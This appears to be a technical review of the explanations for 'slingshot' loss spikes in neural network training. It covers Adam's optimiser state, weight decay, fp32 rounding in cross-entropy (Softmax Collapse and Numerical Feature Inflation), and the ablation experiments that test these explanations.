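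Replacing the quadratic loss with |x|ⁿ, where n is greater than 2, gave a boundary with nearly the right slope. Putting the measured power of 10.9 into the empirical formula gives a coefficient of 3.7, compared with the fitted 2.21. The match is rough, and the work doesn't include a full derivation of the boundary. It does answer an important objection to curvature-based explanations, which is that curvature falls late in training with cross-entropy loss. Steps can destabilise training even then, because the steep part of the loss surface moves closer.

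It is less clear how β₂ affects the frequency of spikes. Bai and colleagues saw fewer spikes in the 187-million-parameter language model when they lowered β₂ from 0.999. But in *Optimization 4*, Ziming Liu (2026) saw fewer when he raised β₂ in a toy model whose curvature slowly increases. Tang and colleagues also found that, inside the region with spikes, the time between them tends to lengthen as β₂ approaches 1.

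These results may be compatible. A larger β₂ makes v decay more slowly, so it takes longer to reach the limit, but v also takes longer to recover afterwards, so spikes should be rarer and larger. A smaller β₂ gives frequent, small spikes that eventually look like ordinary oscillation, so a count of large spikes would fall. This fits an informal observation from the LessWrong experiments on 40-bit parity, where lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.99 seemed to make slingshots smaller and more frequent.

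### How weight decay can trigger a large step

The same parity experiments led to an explanation in which weight decay supplies the push. It is clearest for a network trained with the hinge loss instead of cross-entropy. The correct answer y is either 1 or −1, the network outputs a number ŷ, and the loss is

max(0, 1 − yŷ)

The loss is exactly zero once the output has the right sign and a size of at least 1. Unlike cross-entropy, it doesn't fall further as the output grows beyond that, so a region of weight space can have zero loss and zero gradient.

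When the network enters a region where every training example has zero loss, the running average of gradients, a, fades within a few dozen steps, while the running average of squared gradients, v, decays more slowly. AdamW still shrinks the weights at every step, because it applies weight decay outside Adam's division. Eventually the output on some training example drops below 1. The example may still be classified correctly, but its loss is no longer zero and its gradient returns at full strength.

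By then v may be close to zero, in which case, at Adam's default settings, every weight that receives a gradient moves by 3.2η on the first step, and by more on later steps if the next gradients have the same sign. Because shrinking weights caused the error, the correction makes them larger, and the weight norm jumps. In the recorded runs, updates were larger during a slingshot than at the start of training, and pointed more strongly towards a larger norm than at any other time.

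The timing depends on how long the quiet period lasts. If the gradient returns at its former size, its new contribution to v exceeds what remains of the old value only after √v has fallen to about 3% of its former level, which takes about 6,900 steps at β₂ = 0.999. At a learning rate of 10⁻² and a weight decay of 0.01, the weights halve in about the same time. In one run, the network twice reached the edge of the zero-loss region without a slingshot, possibly because v had not decayed far enough.

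With cross-entropy, the gradient never reaches zero, so the explanation applies only partly. Weight decay shrinks the weights while the loss pushes them to grow. The gradients still became small enough late in training for v to decay exponentially, and the slingshots again coincided with spikes in the gradient and both averages.

To test whether Adam's memory contributes to the instability, one experiment reset AdamW's internal state just before each slingshot in a cross-entropy run. A reset returns both averages and the step counter to zero, so Adam's correction for averages that start at zero applies again. With this correction, the first update is exactly η instead of 3.2η, and later updates stay at η if the gradient holds steady. The resets made the instability much smaller but did not remove the loss spikes entirely. Each reset prevented only the next slingshot, so the run needed several.

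This is good evidence that the optimiser's state affects how severe a slingshot is. The remaining spikes are not surprising, because a reset still allows every weight to move by η at once, and the reset is itself an abrupt change in training. However, we can't tell how reliable the effect is from one illustrated run.

The original division run used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot have triggered its slingshots. Without weight decay, a network's weights stop changing when the gradient is zero. The parity experiments are consistent with this reasoning, since they produced no slingshots under plain Adam, but Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots in many networks with weight decay set to zero.

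They also saw slingshots with β₁ = β₂ = 0 in a four-layer network trained on 256 synthetic examples, which is hard to explain with any account based on Adam's memory. At that setting Adam has no memory, and the update is η g/(|g| + ε), the same rule as in their quadratic model. This means v cannot decay over a quiet period and then lag behind a rising gradient. Many weights can still take large steps at once, though. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a weight with a gradient of 10⁻¹⁰ moves by 1% of η, and one with a gradient of 10⁻⁶ moves by 99% of η. If the gradients of many weights rise from far below ε to well above it, those weights all start taking nearly full steps together. Without weight decay, something else has to make the gradients rise, and one candidate is a rounding error in the loss that removes only part of the gradient.

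## How can rounding errors in the loss set off a slingshot?

The cross-entropy loss on one example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class. When a network is very confident, e^(−m) is so small that the computer rounds 1 + e^(−m) to exactly 1. The computed loss and the correct class's gradient are then zero, but the other classes still have nonzero gradients. According to Liu and colleagues, these remaining gradients gradually distort the last layer and its features until the correct class's gradient returns, which causes a loss spike under Adam.

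### Why 1 plus a small number can equal 1

A floating-point number has an exponent and a fixed number of significant binary digits, or bits. The standard 32-bit format, fp32, has 24 significant bits. It can hold numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but the spacing near 1 is much coarser. The next number above 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. The result of an addition is rounded to the nearest number fp32 can hold, so adding a positive number smaller than 2⁻²⁴ (half that gap) to 1 gives 1.

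Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, uses this rule to find the margin at which the loss fails. In a format with b significant bits, half the gap above 1 is 2^(−b), so e^(−m) disappears from the sum when

e^(−m) < 2^(−b), or equivalently m > b ln 2

For fp32, this precision threshold is 24 ln 2, or about 16.6. The table gives it for two other common formats as well.

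| Format | Significant bits | Half the gap above 1 | Precision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| bf16 | 8 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 5.5 |
| fp32 | 24 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.6 |
| fp64 | 53 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.7 |

Some papers put the fp32 threshold at 23 ln 2, or about 16, because they use the whole gap between 1 and the next number instead of half of it. Half is right because sums round to the nearest number. At a margin of exactly 16, e^(−16) is 1.13 × 10⁻⁷, slightly less than the gap of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, so 1 + e^(−16) rounds up to the next number above 1. The computed loss is then 6% too high rather than zero.

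Liu and colleagues also measure confidence differently, as the correct logit's lead over the largest wrong logit. With 97 classes and equal wrong logits, a lead of 17 corresponds to a margin of only 12.4, because the margin counts the combined probability of all 96 wrong classes. The threshold in the table assumes that the program sums the wrong-class terms before adding them to 1. If it instead starts from 1 and adds the terms one at a time, each can be lost to rounding even when their total would not be.

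### Softmax Collapse

Standard programs subtract the largest logit from every logit before taking exponentials, because in fp32 the exponential of anything above about 88 is too large to store. The correct class's term then becomes e⁰ = 1, and the program adds the tiny terms of the other classes to it.

Barron and colleagues give the example of a network with three classes and logits of 9, −9 and −9, where the first class is correct. Subtracting 9 from each logit gives 0, −18 and −18, whose exponentials are 1, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.52 × 10⁻⁸. The margin is 18 − log 2, or 17.3, which is above the fp32 threshold.

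| Quantity | Exact value | Standard fp32 result |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of exponentials | 1.0000000305 | 1 |
| Loss | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for the correct logit | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| Gradient for each wrong logit | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum of the three gradients | 0 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ |

The correct logit's gradient is its probability minus 1. The computed probability is exactly 1, so this gradient is computed as 0. A wrong logit's gradient is its own probability, 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ divided by 1. This calculation never adds a small number to 1, so it stays accurate until the margin reaches about 88, where the exponentials become too small for fp32.

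Prieto and colleagues identified this error in 2025 and named it Softmax Collapse. They focused mainly on how it stops learning, but they also suggested that it might cause slingshots, since zero gradients would let Adam's second-moment estimate v shrink until a large update threw the network out of the collapsed state. They left open whether it does cause them.

Higher precision only raises the threshold. Maaz tested the softmax function in PyTorch, a machine learning library, by generating random inputs and checking whether the derivatives of each probability added up to zero. One of the failures was in fp64 with logits of 0 and 37, whose difference is just above that format's threshold of 36.7.

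The error comes from the order of the operations. A loss of 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ is easy to store in fp32, and the correct logit's gradient can also be written as

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m))

This gives the right answer even if the denominator rounds to 1. The tools for avoiding the error predate the study of slingshots. *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions* (2019) analyses a method that keeps the largest term out of the sum and uses log1p, a library function that computes log(1 + s) accurately when s is tiny.

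### Why the margins grow that far

At the fp32 threshold, the network assigns a total probability of only 6 × 10⁻⁸ to the wrong answers. It reaches this threshold because scaling up the logits keeps lowering the loss once the network classifies every training example correctly. Prieto and colleagues found that networks learning modular addition collapse sooner with fewer training examples, which are easier to fit. With the smallest training set, a large share of the examples had collapsed before test accuracy improved.

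The optimiser matters too. Under plain gradient descent, each step increases the margin m by an amount proportional to e^(−m), so each extra unit of margin takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before. Gradient descent can also stall completely because of a different rounding error, which Prieto and colleagues observed in the weights. Near 0.1, neighbouring fp32 numbers are 7.5 × 10⁻⁹ apart. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, a gradient of 10⁻⁷ gives a step of 10⁻¹⁰, which is too small to change a weight of 0.1.

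Adam's updates stay close to the learning rate in size even when gradients are this small, so a network trained with Adam can approach the threshold at almost full speed.

### What the remaining gradient does

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, and so doesn't change the loss. The exact gradients therefore add up to zero. After Softmax Collapse, the computed gradients no longer add up to zero.

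In the three-class example, the computed gradient is (0, 1.52, 1.52) × 10⁻⁸, which averages 1.02 × 10⁻⁸ per logit. Subtracting the average leaves (−1.02, 0.51, 0.51) × 10⁻⁸, exactly a third of the true gradient. So the network still gets a push in the right direction, but it is too weak, and all three logits are also pushed down equally.

With K classes and equally likely wrong answers, the part of the computed gradient that points in the correct direction is 1/K of the true gradient. The other part is the same for every logit, ρ/K, where ρ is the residual probability, the total that the network still gives to the wrong classes. For ten classes, this common part accounts for 90% of the squared length of the computed gradient, so the gradient mostly pushes all the logits down by the same amount. Lowering them together doesn't change the true loss, so the loss doesn't push them back up.

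### Numerical Feature Inflation

A network can lower all its logits by moving its classifier weights against its features, or its features against its classifier weights. Liu and colleagues show that after Softmax Collapse it does both, and that each movement speeds up the other. They call this feedback loop Numerical Feature Inflation.

Let Wₖ be the last layer's weights for class k, and h the features of an example, so that the logit is zₖ = Wₖ · h. The gradient for Wₖ is then the gradient for zₖ multiplied by h. Added up over all the classes, these gradients are zero in exact arithmetic, so gradient descent never changes the mean classifier weight,

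W̄ = (W₁ + … + W_K) / K

After collapse, they add up to ρh instead. Averaged over a training set with equally many examples of each class, a step of gradient descent therefore changes W̄ by

W̄ ← W̄ − (ηρ/K) h̄

where h̄ is the mean feature vector and η is the learning rate. The mean feature isn't zero in a ReLU network, because ReLU units never output negative numbers, so W̄ starts to drift.

The gradient for the features is the sum of all the Wₖ, each multiplied by its logit's gradient. Each Wₖ can be split into W̄ and a deviation belonging to that class. In exact arithmetic, the W̄ parts cancel because the logit gradients add up to zero. After collapse, ρW̄ is left over. The deviations contribute nothing to the average, because they add up to zero over balanced classes. The mean feature therefore changes by

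h̄ ← h̄ − ηρ W̄

Each mean now moves in the opposite direction to the other. If the mean feature h̄ is positive along some direction, W̄ drifts towards negative values there. This pushes h̄ further in the positive direction, which makes W̄ drift faster.

To find the rate, combine the two updates into a difference and a sum:

h̄ − √K W̄ is multiplied by 1 + ηρ/√K at each step

h̄ + √K W̄ is multiplied by 1 − ηρ/√K at each step

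The difference grows exponentially and the sum shrinks towards zero, so eventually h̄ = −√K W̄. The two means then point in opposite directions, and both grow at a rate of ηρ/√K per step. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the cosine similarity between them approached −1. Even the correct logits became very negative, because W̄ · h̄ is a term in every logit and is large and negative.

This would explain why the last-layer norm rises before a slingshot. The layer's squared norm is K‖W̄‖² plus the sum of the squared distances of the K class weight vectors from their mean W̄, so it grows with ‖W̄‖ even if the differences between the classes stay the same.

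### What the theory assumes

The derivation depends on neural collapse, a regular arrangement that many classifiers approach late in training. In this arrangement, all examples of a class have nearly the same features. Once the overall mean is subtracted, the class means are equally long and as far apart in angle as possible, and the classifier weights line up with them. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the weights' deviations from W̄ line up with the class means, and that W̄ is perpendicular to those deviations. They also assume balanced classes.

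The theory treats features as if the gradient could move them directly. In a real network, training can move them only by changing the weights of earlier layers, and a change made for one example affects others. Liu and colleagues expect the simplification to be reasonable for deep networks but possibly too crude for shallow ones.

The strongest assumption is that ρ stays nearly constant while the means grow. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. At large margins the loss is almost equal to ρ, so under this textbook theory ρ would also fall as 1/t, and the means would grow as a power of t instead of exponentially.

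Collapse may itself create the missing condition, because it reduces the useful part of the gradient to about 1/K of its true size. This should slow the growth of the margins and therefore the fall in ρ. Liu and colleagues found that, in the image classifiers that had slingshots, ρ fell slowly or levelled off before the spike.

### Why the loop needs Adam

With an ordinary learning rate, the feedback is far too slow to matter. The number of steps in which the means double is approximately

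√K ln 2 / (ηρ)

With ten classes and ρ = 10⁻⁷, roughly its value at the fp32 threshold, doubling takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ steps at a learning rate of 10⁻³. But after a long period of tiny gradients, Adam's effective learning rate approaches its maximum of η/ε, which is 10⁵ at the default settings. Doubling then takes about 220 steps, and a thousandfold increase takes about 2,200.

The formula also suggests why a larger ε prevents slingshots. At ε = 10⁻⁵ the ceiling is only 100, so doubling takes about 220,000 steps. Thilak and colleagues saw no slingshots at this setting in a run of 500,000 steps, which is long enough for little more than two doublings even if the network had collapsed at the start. Their network had 97 possible answers rather than ten, which would make growth even slower at the same ρ.

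The exponential law is a result about gradient descent, so it should be most accurate for Adam once collapse has made the gradients very small. While the gradients are well below ε, Adam multiplies all of them by nearly the same factor, so it behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a very large learning rate. When the gradients are larger, Adam divides each one by its own recent size. The updates can then have a nonzero sum even if the gradients add up to zero, so W̄ can drift without any rounding error.

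### From feature growth to a loss spike

A shift that affects all logits equally doesn't change any prediction, so inflation alone can't cause a spike. Liu and colleagues argue that it can lead to one because the features of different examples move at different speeds. An example close to the boundary between two classes has a larger ρ, and its features move faster along the direction of the mean feature.

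Examples of the same class therefore spread out, until differences within a class are comparable to those between classes. An update that increases the distance between two class means can then reduce an outlier's margin. Eventually an outlier's margin falls below the precision threshold, and its correct-class gradient becomes nonzero again.

When this gradient returns, its computed value jumps from zero to 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, because the first value above 1 that the sum of exponentials can take is 1 + 2⁻²³. The true value at the fp32 threshold is 6 × 10⁻⁸. The computed gradient is still tiny, but it is large compared with the gradients Adam has been averaging.

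Liu and colleagues estimate the resulting update for a single weight, with η = 10⁻³, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸. They take the previous gradient to be 3 × 10⁻⁹, the average they measured before a spike, and the new one to be 1.19 × 10⁻⁷. Adam's two averages become

a = 0.9 × (3 × 10⁻⁹) + 0.1 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷) = 1.46 × 10⁻⁸

√v = √(0.95 × (3 × 10⁻⁹)² + 0.05 × (1.19 × 10⁻⁷)²) = 2.7 × 10⁻⁸

and the update size is

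10⁻³ × (1.46 × 10⁻⁸) / (2.7 × 10⁻⁸ + 10⁻⁸) ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴

The measured updates agree well with this. Before the spike, weights in the last layer moved by about 10⁻⁵ per step. At the spike, the updates clustered tightly around 4 × 10⁻⁴ and −4 × 10⁻⁴. Because so many weights moved this far at once, the predictions became almost random.

However, the agreement is weak evidence that the gradient came from rounding. At these settings, the first update after a long quiet period is 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a new gradient of 1.19 × 10⁻⁷, and it never exceeds 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ however large the gradient is. Almost any sudden gradient would therefore have produced peaks in about the same place. The peaks do show that many weights received a new gradient at the same time, after a period of very small gradients.

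The estimate also doesn't reproduce how much smaller the steps were before the spike. A steady gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁹ would move a weight by 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ per step, more than twenty times the measured 10⁻⁵. This may be because the earlier gradients kept changing sign and largely cancelled in Adam's first average, whereas the calculation assumes a steady gradient.

The theory covers the growth before the spike but not the recovery. After a spike, the weight norms stay roughly constant, while the mean feature and the logits quickly return to their earlier sizes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers had gradually aligned with patterns in the inputs, which amplified the features, and that the large update breaks this alignment. This is only a hypothesis, but it would allow the features to shrink without the weight norms falling.

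### How weight decay can end the collapse

Barron and colleagues agree that Softmax Collapse causes the spikes, but their account doesn't require exponential growth or neural collapse. Once every example in a batch is above the precision threshold, the gradients nearly vanish and v decays. Then either weight decay or the remaining wrong-class updates bring a few examples back below the threshold. Their gradients return, Adam divides them by a small denominator, and the loss spikes.

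With weight decay, this resembles the explanation for networks trained with the hinge loss, because rounding also gives cross-entropy a region where the loss is exactly zero. In that region, the gradient that would normally oppose weight decay is mostly missing.

Weight decay can end the collapse quickly. Barron and colleagues use λ = 1 and η = 10⁻³ in their main experiments, so weight decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. If it shrinks the last layer and nothing else changes, logits of 9, −9 and −9 fall in size to about 8.66, −8.66 and −8.66 after 38 steps, and their margin drops below the fp32 threshold. Over those steps, v only halves at β₂ = 0.98. Collapse therefore can't account for most of the fall in v in such a case, and much of it must happen earlier, as the margins approach the threshold and all the gradients shrink together.

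The two accounts are compatible. Numerical Feature Inflation describes in detail how wrong-class updates could lower some margins without weight decay. Explaining the original slingshot runs requires such a mechanism. With strong weight decay, the margins can fall below the threshold before the means grow much.

### The equilibrium margin

If weight decay opposes the growth of the margin, there should be a point where the two balance. Whether a network collapses then depends on which side of the precision threshold this point lies.

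Barron and colleagues find it by asking when AdamW stops changing a weight θ. If the gradient g has settled, Adam's first average equals g and the root of the second equals |g|, so the update is zero when

g / (|g| + ε) + λθ = 0

The learning rate, β₁ and β₂ have all dropped out. Solving for the gradient gives

|g| = ελ|θ| / (1 − λ|θ|)

which is approximately ελ|θ| when λ|θ| is small. Late in training, the gradient is proportional to e^(−m), so taking logarithms gives a margin of log(1/ε) plus a constant. The constant depends on the weight decay, the size of the weights and how strongly they affect the logits. Barron and colleagues leave it out and predict an equilibrium margin of

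m* ≈ log(1/ε)

For the default ε of 10⁻⁸, the predicted equilibrium margin is 18.4, slightly above the fp32 threshold of 16.6. A network computing its loss in fp32 would therefore reach the threshold before equilibrium. With ε = 10⁻⁷, the predicted margin is 16.1, which is below the threshold, so the network can settle without collapsing. The equilibrium lies above the threshold when ε is smaller than 2^(−b), which is 6 × 10⁻⁸ for fp32.

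The constant could easily matter here, because the default equilibrium is only 1.8 above the threshold. Barron and colleagues measured the equilibrium using a loss function that avoids the rounding error, so that collapse would not interfere. The final margins in fp32 were 17.9, 27.4 and 36.8 for ε of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹² and 10⁻¹⁶, compared with predictions of 18.4, 27.6 and 36.8. The constant was therefore close to zero, at least in this small transformer. All three runs used addition modulo 31 with the same weight decay, so a different network could settle further from the prediction.

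Without weight decay, nothing balances the growth, and the margins in Barron and colleagues' runs kept rising past log(1/ε). They should rise more slowly beyond that point, because Adam then behaves like gradient descent with a fixed learning rate of η/ε. At ε = 10⁻⁵, the slowdown starts at a margin of about 11.5, and getting from there to the fp32 threshold takes roughly 100 times as long as the first unit of margin beyond 11.5. A large ε can therefore delay a slingshot even before inflation begins, by delaying the collapse.

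## Which explanation do the experiments support?

Raising Adam's ε removes slingshots in most experiments, but this fits every explanation that relies on a large effective learning rate. More useful experiments change something that only one explanation depends on. When researchers change only how the computer calculates the cross-entropy loss, the spikes disappear, so rounding error in that calculation is necessary for many slingshots. It can't cause all of them, because similar spikes occur with losses that don't have this error.

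### Changing one thing at a time

Liu and colleagues changed one part of the training at a time in networks that reliably had slingshots. The baseline was Adam in fp32 with no weight decay. They trained four kinds of image classifier with five random seeds each, and all 20 baseline runs had spikes, so a lack of spikes in an altered run is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Change | Effect on slingshot spikes |
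|---|---|
| All calculations in fp64 | None occur |
| Only the loss in fp64 | None occur |
| Logit gradients shifted so that they add up to zero | None occur |
| ε raised from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | Fewer |
| ε raised to 10⁻⁵ | None occur |
| Batch normalisation just before the last layer | None occur |
| Batch normalisation only in earlier layers | Still occur |
| Layer normalisation just before the last layer | Occur sooner |
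| Bias terms in the last layer | Occur sooner |
| Lower learning rate (10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ tested) | More likely |
| All logits kept within 100 of the largest | Still occur |
| Label smoothing | None occur, but other spikes appear |
| Adam replaced by gradient descent at η = 10⁵ once the loss is zero | One spike at about the same epoch, then divergence |

Computing only the loss in fp64 is the more informative of the two precision tests. The weights and features stay in fp32, so rounding errors in the rest of the network can't cause the spikes. The change raises the precision threshold from a margin of 16.6 to 36.7, where the loss is about 10⁻¹⁶, and few training runs last long enough to reach that margin.

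The limit on the logits prevents a different numerical error. When one logit is more than about 103 below another, the exponential of the difference is too small for fp32 to store, so the computer replaces it with zero. The spikes continued when no logit could fall more than 100 below the largest, so the error that matters is the loss of a small number when the computer adds it to 1.

### The corrected cross-entropy

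Barron and colleagues removed this addition from the loss. If class 1 is correct, let

s = e^(z₂ − z₁) + … + e^(z_K − z₁)

This sum equals e^(−m), where m is the margin, and the loss is

log1p(s)

Here log1p is the library function that avoids the rounding. For a wrong class j, the gradient is

e^(zⱼ − z₁) / (1 + s)

and for the correct class it is

−s / (1 + s)

The correct logit enters the loss only through the differences zⱼ − z₁. Automatic differentiation therefore computes its gradient as the negative sum of the other logits' gradients. The denominator can still round to 1, but the numerator keeps the small number, so the gradient stays nonzero until the margin reaches about 88.

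For logits of 9, −9 and −9, the corrected loss restores the gradient of −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ that the standard one rounds to zero.

If the network is badly wrong, s can be too large to store. The full version therefore takes out the largest difference b, or 0 if all the differences are negative:

b + log1p( e^(z₂ − z₁ − b) + … + e^(z_K − z₁ − b) + e^(−b) − 1 )

The first code that Barron and colleagues published had a bug that produced invalid gradients when all logits but one were effectively minus infinity. They have since fixed the bug, and it was not in the code they used to produce their results.

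Comparing the standard and corrected loss formulas is the cleanest of the experiments, because both define exactly the same mathematical function and the optimiser and number format can stay the same. If slingshots came only from the shape of the exact loss surface and Adam's rules, both versions should produce them, but they disappeared with the corrected loss. In one pair of runs on a² + b² modulo 97, without weight decay, the two versions behaved alike until about step 1,250. The margin then reached the fp32 threshold, and only the standard version spiked.

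The failures also shift with the threshold when the format changes. The table gives the final margins of a small transformer trained with weight decay on addition modulo 31. A smaller ε lets the margin grow further, as long as nothing interrupts its growth.

| Loss | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² | ε = 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, bf16 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 |
| Standard, fp32 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 12.7 |
| Standard, fp64 | 17.9 | 27.4 | 30.1 |
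| Corrected, any format | 17.9 | 27.4 | 36.8 |

The fp64 result at ε = 10⁻¹⁶ is especially convincing because the standard loss works at this higher precision until the network nears the higher threshold, and then it fails again.

The reverse experiment appeared earlier, in the appendix to *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, which briefly reports that lowering the precision of the loss calculation could induce slingshots in a one-layer transformer. It suggests that many gradients then round to zero, which widens the differences in scale between gradients and disrupts an adaptive optimiser. This is close to the later explanation, but it doesn't identify the specific error, in which the correct class loses its gradient while the others keep theirs. The appendix also gives no plot of this result and doesn't name the number format used.

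### Why collapse alone is not enough

In bf16 the standard loss got stuck at a margin of about 5.5 instead of spiking repeatedly. The correct class loses its gradient there too, but the probabilities of the wrong classes still add up to about 0.004. Gradients of this size probably keep v from falling far, so Adam's effective learning rate doesn't grow large enough to amplify a returning gradient.

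Two of Liu and colleagues' changes prevented the spikes even though they left the rounding error in place. One subtracts the mean of the K logit gradients from each gradient, so that they add up to zero. After collapse, this removes the equal downward push on every logit but leaves the useful gradient at about 1/K of its true size. The useful gradient would still jump K-fold if an example fell back below the threshold, yet there were no spikes. In these runs, then, a gradient that can switch off and on is not enough to cause spikes. The equal downward push seems to be necessary, as the theory of Numerical Feature Inflation predicts.

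The result of adding batch normalisation just before the last layer supports the same explanation. Batch normalisation subtracts each feature's average over the batch, which removes the mean feature that inflation acts on. The network then stayed at a loss of exactly zero without spiking. Layer normalisation rescales each example separately, so it can't remove a direction that all the examples share. It also limits the length of the features. Liu and colleagues suggest that this makes slingshots happen earlier, because a smaller change of angle is then enough to push a margin below the threshold.

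Thilak and colleagues saw slingshots in an image network despite its batch normalisation. This seems contradictory, but the normalisation came before further ReLU units, which give the features a nonzero mean again. Batch normalisation also changes the scale of the features as well as their mean, so subtracting the mean gradient is the better test.

That subtraction is a poor fix because it leaves the network with only a fraction of the useful gradient. In Barron and colleagues' runs at ε = 10⁻¹², the margin stopped at 18.9, compared with 27.4 for the corrected loss.

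### What Adam contributes

Gradient descent keeps no running averages, so it has no v that could decay or lag. When Liu and colleagues switched to it after the loss had reached zero, they set the learning rate to 10⁵, the highest effective learning rate Adam could have reached. The spike came at about the same epoch as with Adam. Gradient descent then kept this learning rate and never recovered, whereas Adam's v rises after a spike and shortens the steps. A slingshot can therefore start without a lag in v. Adam makes a cycle possible by raising the effective learning rate before the spike and lowering it afterwards.

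Experiments with different decay rates also count against the simple quadratic model. On the one-weight loss ½x², Bai and colleagues found only a slight bump followed by small oscillations when β₁ and β₂ were both 0.9, because v then responds quickly to the gradient. Liu and colleagues still saw sudden large updates in their networks at this setting. Their formula predicts an update of 3 × 10⁻⁴ at this setting and 10⁻³ at β₂ = 0.999, and the measured sizes agreed in both cases. These results still fit the steep walls described by Tang and colleagues, who found recurring spikes in a division network whenever β₂ was above about 0.73.

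Rounding can also help to explain the slingshots that Thilak and colleagues saw with β₁ = β₂ = 0, where Adam uses only the current gradient. If ε is 10⁻⁸, a gradient that returns at 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ moves a weight by 92% of the learning rate in a single step.

The inflation theory fits less well with one of Thilak and colleagues' runs on synthetic data, which had slingshots even at ε = 10⁻⁵. At that setting, with eight classes and a residual probability of 10⁻⁷, the means should take about 200,000 steps to double, so inflation would have been very slow.

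The other is the effect of the learning rate. Reducing it from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁵ lowers the ceiling η/ε by a factor of a thousand, which should make inflation a thousand times slower, yet lower learning rates made slingshots more likely. Liu and colleagues suggest that large steps add noise and keep the network out of sharp minima. This explanation relies on the shape of the loss surface, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that slingshots are numerical artefacts. Alternatively, large steps may keep pushing a few examples back below the threshold, so that the whole training set never collapses at once.

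### Is a slingshot an edge-of-stability effect?

Liu and colleagues argue that it isn't, because the curvature of the cross-entropy loss vanishes late in training. Let q be the predicted probabilities and y the correct answer, with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the weights. The Hessian for one example is

H = Jᵀ (diag(q) − qqᵀ) J + Σₖ (qₖ − yₖ) ∇²zₖ

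As q approaches y, the matrix in brackets and every factor qₖ − yₖ go to zero. The whole Hessian therefore goes to zero, provided that J and the second derivatives of the logits stay bounded.

That condition is doubtful just before a slingshot. The entries of J for the last layer are the features themselves, and according to the inflation theory, the mean feature grows exponentially.

Small curvature can also be too much for Adam. By Bai and colleagues' stability limit, a curvature above about 4 × 10⁻⁴ is unstable at an effective learning rate of 10⁵. Liu and colleagues report features with a length of about 100. For an example at the fp32 threshold, the curvature with respect to the last-layer weights is roughly the residual probability times the squared length of the features:

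6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100² = 6 × 10⁻⁴

This is the curvature of one example's loss, and averaging over a training set whose features point in many directions would lower it. The estimate shows that a vanishing Hessian does not guarantee stability, but it is too rough to show that the network is unstable.

The curvature peaks that Thilak and colleagues measured don't contradict the proof, because they came around the time of the loss spike, when the network was making mistakes and q was far from y.

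Liu and colleagues made a more useful, direct comparison by training a narrow network, with hidden layers of only 20 units, in both fp32 and fp64. In fp32 the loss spiked both early and late in training, but in fp64 it spiked only early. The early spikes occurred while the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was still large, as an edge-of-stability effect requires. This is only one network, but it shows that spikes in the same loss curve can have different causes.

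Rounding and curvature could still act together in the late spikes. Inflation lengthens the features, which raises the curvature, so a step that was safe before may become too long. Correcting the loss would prevent both this kind of spike and one caused by a returning gradient alone, so it can't show which occurred. Measuring the rescaled curvature in the last steps before a slingshot, with the original and corrected losses, would help to distinguish them.

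### Spikes that this rounding error cannot explain

The small networks that learned 40-bit parity had slingshots with the hinge loss, which contains no exponentials, so Softmax Collapse can't occur.

Spikes also occur in networks that don't do classification. When Bai and colleagues trained their network for fitting sin(x) + sin(4x) with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the loss spiked twice. This network has no softmax, so softmax collapse can't explain these spikes. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was already above the stability limit at epoch 416, but the loss kept falling until epoch 580, when the curvature along the gradient also crossed the limit. However, these spikes lack the endless growth of the last layer that is typical of slingshots.

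Label smoothing sets the target probability of the correct answer slightly below 1. With a target of 0.9, the best margin is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, which is below even bf16's precision threshold. The probabilities never settle at 0 and 1, so the curvature doesn't vanish. For ten classes, the eigenvalues of the bracketed matrix in the Hessian add up to 0.19, compared with about 10⁻⁷ for an ordinary classifier at the fp32 threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute the spikes under label smoothing to this remaining curvature.

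In Thilak and colleagues' runs with features and last-layer weights of fixed length, training on modular subtraction also became unstable very late, even though the margin was far too small for Softmax Collapse in fp32. At a temperature of 0.25, every logit lies between −4 and 4, so with 97 possible answers the margin can be at most 8 − log 96, or about 3.4.

### One name for several instabilities

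The slingshots in the hinge-loss runs and the division runs probably have different triggers. Weight decay started the slingshots under the hinge loss, but the division runs used no weight decay. The parity experiments produced no slingshots with plain Adam or without weight decay, whereas Thilak et al. and Liu et al. found many.

The inflation theory may explain the negative result. Parity has only two classes, so Softmax Collapse only halves the useful gradient, whereas with 97 classes it removes almost all of it. The margins in a two-class network should therefore keep growing, and the residual probability would fall too quickly for exponential inflation. The parity networks also had just one hidden layer, and Liu and colleagues expect their theory to be less accurate for shallow networks. Together, these points make the absence of slingshots less surprising, though they do not prove that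 slingshots are impossible in this setting.

Whether slingshots occur with strong weight decay may depend on how they are defined. Thilak and colleagues found that stronger weight decay made slingshots disappear from their arithmetic runs. They describe this training as stable in the main text but report in the appendix that the loss remained unstable. Barron and colleagues saw repeated spikes in fp32 with a weight decay of 1, traced them to rounding and called them slingshots. The same event may therefore count as a slingshot if the definition requires only a late loss spike, but not if it also requires the last-layer norm to grow and level off.

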